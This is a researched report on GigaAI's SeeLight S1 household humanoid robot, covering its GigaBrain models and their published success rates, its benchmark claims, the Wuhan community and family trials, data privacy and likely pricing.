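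Letting an outsider choose the tasks can also make a test fairer. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes one such set of challenges, the "Humanoid Olympic Games", which the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. The tasks ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a man's dress shirt and hanging it up. Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat the challenges within months. Given such fast progress, the S1's seven subtasks in June may be a poor guide to what it can do by the end of the year. But developers can practise for a task once it is public, as GigaAI did for its breakfast, so a test of this kind works best if the exact objects and rooms stay secret until the day.

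In its August promotional text, which 今日热点网 carried, GigaAI contrasted the S1's work in a real residential community with "a performance on stage", but it gave no success rate for the work in the community.

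## The GigaBrain models and their published tests

GigaAI has published success rates for its software, though not for the S1. They appear in three papers on GigaBrain, the company's series of vision-language-action models. Huang Guan, Zhu Zheng and Ye Yun co-wrote all three. The newest paper is the most useful here because it includes tests of heating food and washing dishes on Maker H01, the GigaAI robot that Stuff found so similar to the S1.

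### How the series developed

The first model was meant to overcome a shortage of data. Recordings from real robots are expensive and tend to come from the same few rooms, so Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GigaBrain-0*, used GigaWorld, the company's world model, to generate more data from the recordings they had. From one film of a robot folding a white shirt, GigaWorld could make about ten versions with different colours, materials and lighting but the same arm movements. It could also show a scene from a new camera position, make simulated scenes look real, and replace the human hands in first-person films with robot arms.

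To test this, the team trained the model on 50 demonstrations with white garments and then had the robot fold ten garments, nine of them in new colours or textures, five times each. The model generalised poorly when trained only on real recordings. The success rate rose to nearly 70 percent when half of the training examples came from GigaWorld, and passed 80 percent when 90 percent of them did. Generated data helped about as much when the team moved the bowls on a table or changed the camera position. This is useful in a home, where clothes will differ from those in the training set. But a new colour is a small change, and the robot still had only one task.

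The team also recorded 1,182 hours of its own robot data across 3,100 square metres of shops, cafés, offices and homes. The training floor of the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has exactly the same area and a similar mix of rooms, so GigaAI may well have recorded there. That would be a more concrete contribution from the centre than any described in the S1's launch reports.

*GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) added practice to the robot's training. The team first trained a world model on 4,000 hours of robot recordings to predict upcoming camera images and a value that rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the task. They then trained the robot's control model with these predictions as an extra input. The robot attempted the tasks, and an expert took over when it failed. Software cut the jerky handovers out of the recordings so that the robot would not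 learn them. The team trained both models on the new recordings and could then repeat the cycle.

With this method the robot came close to a perfect score at folding laundry, packing boxes and making espresso. At packing boxes and making espresso, it beat RECAP, a similar method from the American company Physical Intelligence, by about 30 percentage points. Wang and colleagues do not seem to state how many attempts these rates are based on. They also say in the abstract that the robot completes complex tasks "without failure" and cite videos as evidence, which is weak support for a claim about failure rates.

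GigaBrain-0.7 followed in August. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a single three-part design that combines planning, prediction and movement. GigaAI has put the basic version online as *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base*, so outside researchers can test it on their own robots.

### One chore, three systems

Suppose someone asks a robot with this software to heat the chicken wings.

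System 2, which does the planning, is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a model takes in images and text and produces text. System 2 receives the camera image and the instruction, writes a short description of the scene, such as "a plate of wings on the counter, a closed microwave", and then names the next subtask, such as "open the microwave door". In the paper's own example, "hang the item on the hanger" becomes "pick up the red hat".

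System 3 is a world model with 5 billion parameters. It uses the current image, the robot's joint positions and the subtask to generate a short video of what should happen next. The last frame serves as a goal image, in this case a microwave with its door open. System 3 also estimates how far the subtask has advanced. Comparing two estimates gives a yes-or-no signal for whether the robot made progress between them.

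System 1 produces the movements. It combines a second 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with a half-billion-parameter network called the action expert. Its inputs are the current image and a few earlier ones, the subtask, the joint positions, a code for the type of robot, the goal image and the progress signal. It outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands for the arms, grippers and base.

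The earlier images matter because a closed microwave looks the same before and after the wings go in. In the one example Ye and colleagues give, a version without this memory kept repeating one movement because the scene kept returning to a state that looked familiar. With the memory, the robot broke out of the loop. They don't report how often either version got stuck. The memory is also short and may not last through two minutes of heating. If it doesn't, System 2 would have to infer from the missing plate that the food is already inside.

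The paper does not describe the progress estimate as an alarm for failures. While the robot is working, System 1 always receives the signal for "progress", whatever is actually happening. This steers it towards the kind of movement that advanced the task in training. The robot also does not compare several possible movements and pick the best. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated value falls sharply when a box lid drops and recovers when the robot picks it up, so the information needed to detect a failure seems to exist. An obvious next step would be to use this information to make the robot stop and check. For now, the robot could still miss a microwave door that looks shut but has not latched.

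System 3 nevertheless improved the results. The team compared the full design with one that had neither the goal image nor the progress signal. On gift wrapping, the success rate rose from zero to 80 percent. On clothes folding, both versions always succeeded, but the full design cut the average time from 107 seconds to 75. On sorting cubes with Maker H01, the success rate rose only from 40 to 55 percent.

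### How flow matching produces a movement

If a glass stands in front of a door handle, a robot arm can reach the handle by passing the glass on the left or the right. A network trained to output the average of its demonstrations would send the arm straight through the middle and knock the glass over. *Flow matching* avoids this by starting from random numbers and turning them, in small steps, into one complete movement.

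For training, the computer takes a recorded movement and mixes it with noise:

$$a_{t:t+H}^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau\, a_{t:t+H}$$

The action expert receives the mixture and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. The training objective, in the notation of Ye and colleagues, measures its error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_{a,\epsilon,\tau}\Big[\big\| (a_{t:t+H} - \epsilon) - v_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}^{\tau}, c, \tau) \big\|_{2}^{2}\Big]$$

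The symbols mean the following:

- $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded action chunk, the list of commands from time $t$ to time $t+H$.
- $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers of the same size, drawn from a normal distribution.
- $\tau$ is the share of the recorded movement in the mixture. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recording itself.
- $a_{t:t+H}^{\tau}$ is the mixture.
- $c$ is the context: the images, the instruction, the joint positions and the other inputs of System 1.
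- $v_{\theta}$ is the action expert, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\|\cdot\|_{2}^{2}$ is the squared length of the difference between the network's output and the correct direction.
- $\mathbb{E}_{a,\epsilon,\tau}$ is the average over many recordings, draws of noise and values of $\tau$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$ is the resulting error, which training makes as small as possible.

The correct direction is $a_{t:t+H} - \epsilon$ because the mixture travels in a straight line from the noise to the recording as $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1. For example, if the recorded command for a single joint is 0.8 and the random number is −0.4, the mixture at $\tau = 0.25$ is −0.1 and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining three quarters of the path gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the recorded command. The network has to output 1.2 from only the −0.1,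 the value of $\tau$ and the context.

In a real kitchen, the action expert has no recording to aim at. It starts from fresh noise, computes a direction, moves the numbers slightly in that direction, and repeats these last two steps until $\tau$ reaches 1. The numbers then form an action chunk that the robot can carry out. Different starting noise might send the arm round the other side of the glass.

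The objective measures how closely the output matches recorded movements, not whether the robot completes a task such as heating chicken. A gripper that closes five millimetres short of a door handle has a tiny error by this measure but fails to open the door. This is a good reason to add practice on real robots, which takes the outcome into account.

During the main training, the team added a second objective, predicting text, so that the model would learn language and movement together. Training the network to move arms may degrade what it has learned about objects such as forks and fridges, so Ye and colleagues scale down the adjustments from movement training before they reach the vision-language part. The earlier GigaBrain models blocked these adjustments entirely.

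### The data behind GigaBrain-0.7

The team trained GigaBrain-0.7 on 37,257 hours of recorded or generated movement, from five kinds of source.

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 20,536 | 55% |
| People using handheld grippers with cameras | 8,252 | 22% |
| Footage generated by a world model | 4,153 | 11% |
| First-person films of human hands | 2,862 | 8% |
| Simulation | 1,454 | 4% |

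There were also about 270 million samples of images with text, including captions, questions about where things are, and examples of which part of an object a robot can grasp or press.

The mix of training data has changed since the spring. GigaBrain-0.5 trained on a little over 10,000 hours, more than 6,000 of them generated by a world model. In 0.7, the generated hours fell to about 4,000, while the real-robot hours grew from about 4,000 to more than 20,000. In 2025, Ye and colleagues had presented generated data as a way to rely less on real robots. GigaAI evidently decided that it needed far more real-robot data, though generated data may still be useful. This helps explain why the company is so keen to get robots into homes.

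The real recordings cover 16 types of robot, but the four largest sources supplied 91 percent of the frames, with Maker H01 supplying 44 percent. The second largest source was Maker M01, which 周 listed under data-recording equipment, separately from the company's robots. The average recording lasts about 41 seconds, which is long enough for a subtask such as putting a plate in a microwave but hardly long enough for making a whole breakfast.

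The team also removed long stretches in which a robot stood still, to focus training on useful movement. This is sensible, but a robot also has to learn to wait during tasks such as heating food.

### Success rates on household tasks

According to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*, GigaAI unveiled Maker H01 in November 2025 and made the first deliveries two months later. The robot has a head, a waist and two arms. Ye and colleagues gave each model extra training on demonstrations of the task, then ran a fixed number of attempts, typically 10 to 20. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The table gives the results for GigaBrain-0.7, the older GigaBrain-0.1 and π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence.

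| Task on Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | GigaBrain-0.1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and heating food | 85.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Clearing and washing dishes | 100.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Arranging tableware | 75.6% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Putting household items away | 91.7% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Sweeping up rice | 45.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Kneading play dough | 79.2% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Sorting cubes | 41.7% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
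| **Average** | **74.1%** | **43.2%** | **45.2%** |

These are good results and a large improvement over GigaBrain-0.1, but the individual figures are less precise than they look. A rate of 85 percent would be 17 successes in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 62 to 97 percent. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at the dishes would be compatible with a true rate of 86 percent. The lead over π0.5 in heating food is still probably real. If each model made 20 attempts and the two were equally good, a gap that wide would occur only about one time in 25.

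GigaBrain also has an advantage in the comparison with π0.5 that has little to do with the three systems. Maker H01 is GigaAI's own robot and the largest source of its training data, whereas π0.5 had to adapt to it from the task demonstrations alone. On the AgileX PiPER, a low-cost pair of arms from another company, π0.5 did much better and the gap shrank. GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84.9 percent there on five similar tasks, against 76.6 percent for π0.5. The paper also discusses Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, but does not include it in the robot tests, perhaps because π0.5 is publicly available.

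It is unclear whether the figures in the table come from the complete design. GigaBrain-0.7 sorts cubes on Maker H01 in 41.7 percent of attempts there. In the separate test of System 3, the success rate was 40 percent without the goal image and progress signal and 55 percent with the complete version. The main comparison may therefore have left out System 3, in which case the full software could be somewhat better than the table suggests. Differences between test sessions could also explain the gap between 41.7 and 55 percent.

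Another set of tests measured whether the robot followed instructions correctly, such as picking up the spoon of a given colour or the fork to the left of the plate. GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84.2 percent on Maker H01, compared with 75.2 percent for π0.5. Some tasks that sound simple were among the hardest. GigaBrain-0.7 picked the right spoon only 56.3 percent of the time, and it picked the right piece of tableware 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for π0.5.

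### Practice and human correction

The highest scores in the paper come from four tasks that the robots kept practising. The team first trained the model on demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 30 percent. It then let the robots attempt the tasks and retrained the model on the results, giving more weight to the attempts that went well, which raised the average to 57.5 percent. Finally, the robots tried again while a person stood ready to take over at difficult moments, and the model learned from each correction. The success rate then reached 100 percent on all four tasks.

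Of the four tasks, only packing a gift box resembles housework. The others are fitting a bearing, installing a mechanical link and threading a cable tie, and their parts hardly vary between attempts. The same method should help with a microwave door, and a month of practice in one kitchen could make a robot very reliable at preparing breakfast there. But the paper does not report how a robot trained this way performs in a different room, so the 100 percent result may be partly due to extensive practice at one workbench. It also does not give the hours of human help involved, which would determine what such practice costs per home.

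### Tests without extra training

Ye and colleagues also tested GigaBrain-0.7 without extra training for the task. On Maker H01, its success rate averaged 58.3 percent on three familiar tasks: folding a heap of clothes, tidying a couch and disposing of rubbish. It averaged 13.3 percent on three tasks in unfamiliar conditions: folding clothes, sorting items and heating food in a microwave. None of these three had a success rate above 30 percent, and one had a rate of zero. On the PiPER arms, the average fell from 63.3 percent on familiar tasks to 26.7 percent in unfamiliar conditions.

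The familiar and unfamiliar sets contained mostly different tasks, so some of the drop may be because the unfamiliar tasks were harder. Unfamiliarity still clearly lowers performance, and the paper describes generalisation as a current limit, especially when the objects, the room and the task all change at once, as they do in a family's kitchen.

The paper also reports that Maker H01 picked out grapes and moved them as asked, although its own training data included neither grapes nor that room. Both robots, which had already learned to fold other clothes, folded garments they had never handled. The paper presents such behaviour as a sign of abilities that emerge with scale. The results are impressive as research, but a success rate of three in ten for hot dinners would still be too low for a buyer.

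The two sets of figures for heating food are the most relevant to the S1. Maker H01 succeeded 85 percent of the time after training on the task, and at best 30 percent of the time without that training and in unfamiliar conditions. The tests differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that much of the performance comes from training on the specific task. The paper does not test the intermediate case, in which a robot that has learned to heat food elsewhere works in a new kitchen, although that result would be the most useful to a family.

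### First places on benchmarks

GigaAI often describes its models as number one. Around the S1's launch, it claimed first place on three major benchmarks, according to TraeAI's *GigaBrain*, an automated digest that warns readers to check its contents. The rankings measure very different things, so the claims are easier to judge separately.

RoboChallenge is the most relevant test because it uses real robots. It sets 30 tasks on 20 robots, which teams control remotely. Wang and colleagues reported that GigaAI's GigaBrain-0.1 ranked first on 9 February 2026, with an average success rate of 51.67 percent, compared with 42.67 percent for π0.5. The model still failed almost half the time, and a family reading "number one in the world" would probably expect better.

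BestHub's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling* gives GigaWorld-1 a score of 62.34 on WorldArena, a ranking of world models, and calls it the first embodied world model to pass 60. GigaAI released the model jointly with Tsinghua University, according to 证券时报's *极佳视界联合清华大学发布具身世界模型GigaWorld-1*. BestHub's *GigaWorld-1 Tops WorldArena Benchmark, Surpassing Google and Nvidia* reports that the model was trained on more than 10,000 hours of video of real robots. The result matters for GigaBrain because System 3 builds on GigaWorld-1. However, the score measures how well a model predicts a scene, and a robot with accurate predictions can still fail at a physical task such as grasping a microwave handle.

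The best record for the summer is a set of leaderboard copies that Ye and colleagues made on 15 August. On RoboColiseum, which tests models in simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones, GigaBrain-0.7 ranked first in following instructions, spatial reasoning and robustness. It led only slightly in following instructions, 0.8166 to 0.8122, and clearly in spatial reasoning, 0.4729 to 0.4062, though its spatial reasoning score was low.

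The other two claims are narrower. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test of two-armed robots, GigaBrain-0.7 came first when scenes were varied at random, scoring 67.9 percent to π0.5's 46.0. When scenes were not varied, π0.5 led by 70.7 percent to 66.8. A model whose score does not drop when the scene changes is arguably the better choice for a home. On EBench, which includes moving around and longer tasks, GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded 33.3 percent of the time. The paper claims this is the best result among the publicly available models it compares, but does not claim first place on the full list.

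Each of these positions applies only to the date it was recorded. One team, for example, entered RoboColiseum's spatial ranking on 14 August, the day before GigaAI copied it, and took second place. The RoboChallenge results from February and the RoboColiseum results from August are good evidence that GigaBrain was among the strongest models of its kind at those times, but they are no evidence that it still leads in December, since most of the leading models are less than a year old.

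After comparing models on MiMo-Embodied, a test of how well models understand physical scenes, the team added MiMo data to the training, and its model's score rose from 0.46 to 0.57. The paper states that the higher score no longer counts as an independent test. GigaAI released this later version, so outsiders will need another benchmark to check its understanding of scenes.

### From Maker H01 to the S1

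Maker H01 and the S1 are probably closely related, but GigaAI does not seem to have explained how closely. Their similar appearance suggests shared parts, but 周 listed SeeLight and Maker as separate robot families in July. The S1 is also missing from the 16 robot types in GigaBrain-0.7's training data, although BestHub describes it as one of the company's two main sources of real-robot recordings. The S1's recordings may have come too late for the August model, or GigaAI may have counted them under Maker H01 because the machines are nearly the same.

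Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, is also an author of the GigaBrain-0.7 paper, though not of the two earlier ones. The S1 very likely uses some version of GigaBrain.

It is not known which GigaBrain version the S1 was running when it served the chicken wings in June. By the spring, GigaAI had released GigaBrain-0, 0.1 and 0.5M, according to Gasgoo's *Raised 2.5 Billion Yuan in a Month*. The first RoboColiseum entry for 0.7 dates from 9 August, nine weeks after the demonstration. The S1 may have run a model derived from 0.5 or an early form of 0.7, and either would have had nearly a month's training in the apartment.

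GigaBrain-1, the next full version, does not seem to have been released under that name by early December. Securities Times reported that GigaAI released two "world action models" on the same day. Since Zhou used almost the same term for the GigaBrain series, a successor may already exist under a different name.

If an S1 with GigaBrain-0.7 heated food as reliably as Maker H01 did after training, it would succeed 85 percent of the time. If the chore had twelve independent steps, each would have to succeed about 98.7 percent of the time. A family that asked for breakfast every morning would see the robot fail about once a week. At GigaBrain-0.1's success rate of 40 percent, it would fail most mornings. These rates come from a different robot trained for the task, so they are at best a rough guide to an S1 in the apartment where it had practised. For an S1 on its first morning in somebody's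 home, the weaker results in unfamiliar conditions are a better comparison.

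## The plan to place 100 robots in households

GigaAI has announced two programmes to get the S1 into unfamiliar homes, and because each involves 100 robots, reports often merge them.

| | Community test | Family trial |
|---|---|---|
| Announced start | Late May 2026 | Third quarter of 2026, earlier given as the first half of 2027 |
| Housing | An Optics Valley community for employees of high-tech companies | Families' own homes in Wuhan |
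| Participants | Presumably the tenants, though no report describes them | Families with elderly people, children or pets |
| Who pays | Probably a customer that GigaAI has not named | GigaAI |
| Known progress by early December 2026 | Some robots at work, according to the company | No report of a start |

### The community test

In a Changjiang Daily interview after the launch, Zhu Zheng said that 100 S1s would go to housing reserved for employees in high-tech industries from late May, according to tech360.tv's summary. Humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, which relays an article in the American magazine Fast Company, says the robots would go to "employees' homes" and calls this internal testing. That wording suggests GigaAI's own staff would take robots home, but this is probably a misreading, since eWeek also wrote of employee housing linked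 to high-tech industrial zones. The difference matters because GigaAI's engineers would know how to restart a stuck robot and might be slow to complain about it.

The August promotional text that 今日热点网 carried finally named the place, 光谷之寓 (*Guanggu zhi yu*), which means roughly "Optics Valley Residence".

A housing complex like this is a sensible place to start because an engineer based on site can reach any robot in minutes and, if the floor plans repeat, much of what the robot learns in one flat will carry over to the next. Huang Qingqiu, co-founder and technology chief of the robotics company 墨奇智能, recommended something similar at a conference in Wuzhen in November. According to 人民日报海外版, Huang called the home the end point for embodied AI, but thought it more realistic to develop a robot's skills first in places such as hotels and apartment buildings, where the work is frequent and the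 developer can collect data.

The same advantages make these flats an easier test. Testing a hundred robots in flats built to three or four plans would show less about how well they generalise than testing twenty in twenty unrelated homes. The tenants are also probably younger than the average Wuhan household and out for most of the day, so the robots would meet few toddlers or grandparents, a gap the family trial would fill.

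It is less clear who pays for the community test. 智东西 wrote, in a report on the June funding round that stays close to the company's wording, that the S1 had won China's first 100-unit order for real homes. In *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*, Dou (2026) wrote "about 100 orders", which suggests a hundred separate customers. The Chinese wording points to one order for 100 robots, and so to an institutional buyer, perhaps the operator of the housing. Neither article names a buyer or a price.

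The order and the community test are probably the same thing, because the number of robots and the setting match, and a free trial would not need an order. If so, somebody has agreed to take 100 robots whose hardware, judging by Zhu's statements, costs roughly 20 million yuan (about 3 million dollars) in total. That would be encouraging for the business, though an institution that wants to promote Optics Valley's robots may have reasons to buy them that a family does not. Factories are a bigger market for GigaAI so far. The same announcement included a plan to place 1,000 Maker robots with the car-parts manufacturer Longsheng Technology over three years.

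### Conflicting dates

The reports differ on both programmes. Oneindia's *China Launches AI Robot Maid* belongs with the May reports in the table because it describes the same plan in nearly the same words.

| Report | The first 100 robots | The free family places |
|---|---|---|
| tech360.tv, eWeek and Oneindia, from Zhu's May interview | Due in employee housing later that month | First half of 2027 |
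| 武, 7 June | Already in the community, testing under way | Applications planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Shen and Du, 7 June | Already in "household testing" | Open to real households in the third quarter of 2026 |
| China Daily, 8 June | Not mentioned | Start in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 智东西 and Dou, 15 June | Ordered, with large-scale operation or delivery from the third quarter of 2026 | Not mentioned |
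| 今日热点网, 25 August | At work in 光谷之寓, number not given | Not mentioned |

The word "already" seems to come from a single sentence in 武's article, which says that the first hundred robots had moved into the community and begun testing at scale. Robots in the community could be in a common room or an empty flat, but the English reports made a stronger claim. Shen and Du described household testing, and a second eWeek article placed the robots in "household environments". None of these journalists described seeing an S1 in a tenant's home.

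The timing also makes a full deployment by then unlikely. The reporters visited on 5 June, sixteen days after the launch, and GigaAI's team had needed most of a month to train the robots for the model apartment alone. In sixteen days, workers could have delivered 100 robots and let each one map its rooms, but they could hardly have taught the robots to do chores in 100 flats. The robots could have done without that teaching if their skills already transferred well enough to new homes, but the company would surely have said so.

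The funding announcement of 15 June is the source closest to GigaAI on this point, and it puts the start of large-scale operation in the following quarter. A company raising money has an incentive to exaggerate its progress, so its statement that the main work has yet to begin is credible. Dou wrote "mass delivery", while 智东西 used a phrase that means operation at scale. Dou's wording implies that most of the robots had not yet left the factory, but under the Chinese wording they could already have been in the building for testing. Most likely, some S1s were placed in 光谷之寓 around the beginning of June, and regular work for tenants was to follow from July.

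Zhu, the closest source on the family trial, gave both dates within about three weeks. Several outlets reported the 2027 date, but they all seem to rely on the same Changjiang Daily interview, so they aren't independent confirmation. The third-quarter 2026 date is newer, and Zhu gave it directly to the Global Times, which would normally settle the matter in favour of 2026.

Both dates could also be right, since a family could apply in September 2026 and receive its robot the following spring. 武 wrote that the team planned to offer the places and open applications in the third quarter, and Zhu said that trial programmes would be "opened to real households" then. But GigaAI does not seem to have published such a timetable, and it may instead have brought the trial forward after the public response in May and June. There is no sign of a start by December, so the first half of 2027 now looks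 like the more realistic date for placing robots in homes.

### How the family trial would work

GigaAI had not released the full terms when China Daily wrote about the trial in June, but more than 2,000 people had already messaged the company on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, asking to take part. One, a working woman worn out by caring for two children and her elderly parents, wanted more time with the children. A couple, both 75 and living without help, hoped for a robot that would cook, clean, remind them to take their medicine and chat with them. Another woman, whose two dogs and two cats kept wrecking her home, was curious whether a robot could really help.

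If every message were an eligible application, about one in twenty would succeed. The real odds are unknown, because sending a message takes little effort and some of the senders probably live outside Wuhan.

These hopes go well beyond what the S1 could do in June. The 75-year-old couple would gain the most from a good home robot but would also find a bad one hardest to live with, since someone has to pick up what it drops. Wuhan residents whom 武 stopped at random were more reserved than the people writing to the company. They asked whether such a robot would be practical and worth the money, and one wanted it to improve people's lives rather than be a passing novelty.

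Zhu told China Daily that GigaAI would choose participants on the principle of "reflecting real-life households and covering diverse family structures". That is the right way to find problems, because a robot that copes with a retired couple may still fail in a home with toys and dogs. But it leaves few homes of each kind. Households with elderly people, children or pets, alone or in combination, fall into seven groups, so an even split would put about 14 families in each. If ten of the 14 families in a group were satisfied, the true share among similar families could be anywhere from about 42 to 92 percent. The trial could show which kinds of home cause trouble, but it could not measure satisfaction precisely for each kind.

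The participants will also be people who wanted a robot and got one free. They may forgive failures that would annoy a buyer, and their use of a free robot won't show whether anyone would pay for one. The organizers could learn more by offering each family the robot at a realistic price when the trial ends and counting how many buy it.

GigaAI promises guidance on using the robot and channels for feedback. Huang Quanzhou of the Innovation Center expects the trial to help work out a commercial model for maintenance and after-sales service. The published details leave out how long a family keeps the robot, how quickly an engineer comes when it breaks down, and who pays if it damages the home or hurts someone. A family with a toddler would need those answers before signing. The level of support would also affect the results, because a robot with an engineer on call every day will look much better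 than one that customers have to manage by themselves.

Money is probably not what is holding the trial back. At roughly 200,000 yuan of hardware each, 100 free robots would cost 20 million yuan, or 2 percent of the 1 billion yuan the company raised in June. Staff to install, monitor and repair them in homes across a city of more than ten million people may be harder to find, and the S1 may not be ready.

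### What the robot could record in a home

The S1 needs at least cameras, a microphone and a map of the rooms. GigaAI has not published a list of the robot's sensors, so it is unclear how many cameras it has, which way they point and whether they keep recording while the robot is idle.

Even the minimum data would reveal a great deal about a household. The map shows the floor plan and the furniture. Images from an ordinary day of chores would include faces, medicine packets, letters on the table and open laptop screens, and a robot that cleans the bathroom may enter while someone is using it. A microphone that listens for "Xiaoguang" can pick up a quarrel or a telephone call to the bank. The times of orders to the robot also show when the home is usually empty, which would be useful to a burglar.

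Ye Yun told China Daily that GigaAI would collect the data generated while the robot performs tasks, with the users' informed consent. He said the company would use the data only for "product research and optimization", to check functions, find faults and improve the product. If "while the robot performs tasks" means that recording stops between chores, that limit is the most useful part of the promise.

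The limit on purpose is looser than it sounds because GigaAI's products include its models, so training the next GigaBrain on recordings of a family's breakfasts would count as product research. 智东西 reports that the company offers its models to other robot makers and to industrial customers through software, programming interfaces and licences. The recordings might never leave GigaAI, but what a model learned from them could end up in a factory robot. Informed consent requires explaining this to families, many of whom would then accept it.

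The data would be valuable to GigaAI. If 100 robots recorded for the full eight hours of a battery charge, they would produce 800 hours a day and match all the real-robot data used to train GigaBrain-0.7 in 26 days. At one hour a day, which is more likely, this would take almost seven months. Even at the higher rate, the homes would supply only a small part of the million hours of training data that the company aims to have by the end of 2026. They would add variety, though, because the robots would record in a hundred different kitchens with ordinary, unstaged mess.

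Consent is also harder to obtain in a home than on a phone. The cameras will record the person who signs, but also grandparents, visitors, a neighbour's child and the plumber. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats data about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it. The law also lets people withdraw consent. If a family does so, the company can delete its recordings, but it can't easily remove their influence from a model it has already trained.

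The only safeguards GigaAI has published are Ye's statement and one sentence in the August text, in which the company says it strictly follows the rules on data security and personal information. Neither covers where the recordings are stored, how long they are kept, who can watch them or whether a family can delete them. They also don't cover whether staff could take control of the robot remotely when it gets stuck, which would sometimes give a stranger a live view inside the home.

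Other companies have been more specific. *WAIC观察｜机器人进家* (胡, 2026), a report from an AI conference in Shanghai in July, cites Tian Hua, chief executive of 上纬新材, which sells small companion robots. He said the company's products ask the user before switching the camera on or off. Some other robot companies there said they process and store data such as home layouts and habits on the device and do not upload them. These are also the makers' assurances, but a technician with access to the robot could check them.

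Liu Shaoshan told 人民日报海外版 that home robots need hardware isolation, encryption, security audits and limits on who can access the data, in addition to processing on the machine. An audit would be the most useful for the family trial, because a family can't find out what the robot sends at night. GigaAI could commission one before the first robot is delivered.

Keeping every recording on the robot would conflict with the purpose of the trial, however, because GigaAI's models can't learn much from recordings the company never receives. A reasonable compromise would be for the robot to blur faces and screens itself, upload only the seconds around a failure, and let the family watch each clip before sending it.

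### What an S1 would cost

According to a survey by GigaAI's Wuhan company, the public considers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 7,400 to 14,800 dollars) an acceptable price. China Daily, which reported the figure, did not say how many people the company surveyed or what they thought the robot would do. Their expectations of the robot probably affected their answers more than anything else, since most people would pay more for a robot that reliably does all the housework than for one that takes eight minutes to serve chicken wings.

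The other widely quoted figure, about 15,000 dollars, is a target for the S1's hardware cost, though some reports present it as a price. According to eWeek's account of the May interview, Zhu hoped to bring the hardware cost below 100,000 yuan, or about 14,700 dollars, by June 2027, roughly halving it. Humanoid.guide, again relaying Fast Company, reports that the robot will reach shops that month for about 15,000 dollars. The accounts closer to the interview don't mention a sales date.

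The selling price has to cover software, delivery, repairs, shops and profit as well as hardware. Assuming hardware makes up two thirds of the price, a robot with 100,000 yuan of parts would sell for 150,000 yuan, or about 22,000 dollars. That is 50 percent more than the top of the survey's range. To sell the S1 for 100,000 yuan under the same assumption, GigaAI would have to cut the hardware cost to about 67,000 yuan, a third of what it is now. The company could sell below cost for a while to win customers and data, and it has enough money to do so for a few thousand robots.

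Arms alone can take up much of such a budget. An exhibitor in Wuzhen told 人民日报海外版 that one arm for a massage robot costs 30,000 yuan to make. Two would cost 60,000 yuan, before the base, battery and computer. This is only a rough guide, because an arm that presses on people's backs may well need better parts than one that carries toast. A visitor with back pain liked the massage but said she would wait until the machine was cheaper.

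Shang said the robots are still too expensive for ordinary families, and that the team hopes to cut the cost by mass-producing them and using core components made in China.

If a family paid 100,000 yuan for the robot and it lasted five years, it would cost about 55 yuan a day, not counting repairs and electricity. If it saved an hour of housework every day, the family could compare that cost with a cleaner's hourly rate. But it would save little time if someone had to stay nearby to step in when it failed.

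Renting would lower the risk for a family. 胡 reported that at the Shanghai conference, the company 未来不远 was offering a home robot for 3,000 yuan a month. The robot mainly keeps children company and watches over old people who live alone, though it can also tidy away toys and clothes. Renting it for 33 months costs about as much as buying a 100,000-yuan robot, but a disappointed family can return it after one month. GigaAI does not seem to have announced a rental plan for the S1.

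Forecasts of when ordinary families will buy home robots range from three years to well over five. Shang gave three to five years, which 武 called optimistic. Huang Quanzhou expects humanoids to become more common in expensive residential communities and care homes within one to three years, and in ordinary homes in five years or more. Zhu, according to tech360.tv's summary, expects big advances in the technology and its commercialisation by 2028. All three have a professional interest in the robots' success, yet none expects ordinary homes to have one within two years.

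In November, 人民日报海外版 reported that the industry also expected home robots in the next three to five years, but for patrolling the home, fetching things, simple tidying and giving old people non-medical help. That is much less than the S1's promotional video shows, and a useful robot that a family can buy by 2030 may still be unable to cook a dish such as tomatoes and eggs.

China Daily cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China will have 302.3 million humanoids by 2050. That figure is too precise for a market that barely exists. Forecasts that far ahead are also of little help here, because the S1's prospects depend on the next three years.

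### Red Star Macalline and progress since the summer

The latest detailed news of the S1 is the August agreement with Red Star Macalline. Zhu and Sun Shaoyan, GigaAI's co-founder and vice-president for products, visited the furniture chain's headquarters and met its executive president, Zhu Jiagui. According to the text published by 今日热点网, they reached a consensus on working together, which may be less than a signed contract. The text doesn't give the number of robots or malls, a starting date or a sum of money.

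The two companies plan to try robots as greeters, guides and patrols in the malls. None of these first jobs is housework. The companies also plan to explore opening shops where customers can try the robots.

The malls could still be useful for the S1. Each contains many rooms furnished by different designers, so a robot could practise finding the table, the sofa and the cupboard in dozens of layouts. The rooms would lack the mess of a real home, such as dirty dishes in the sink or a toddler's socks under the bed. The malls would also give GigaAI a place to sell robots, which it will need if the price ever falls far enough.

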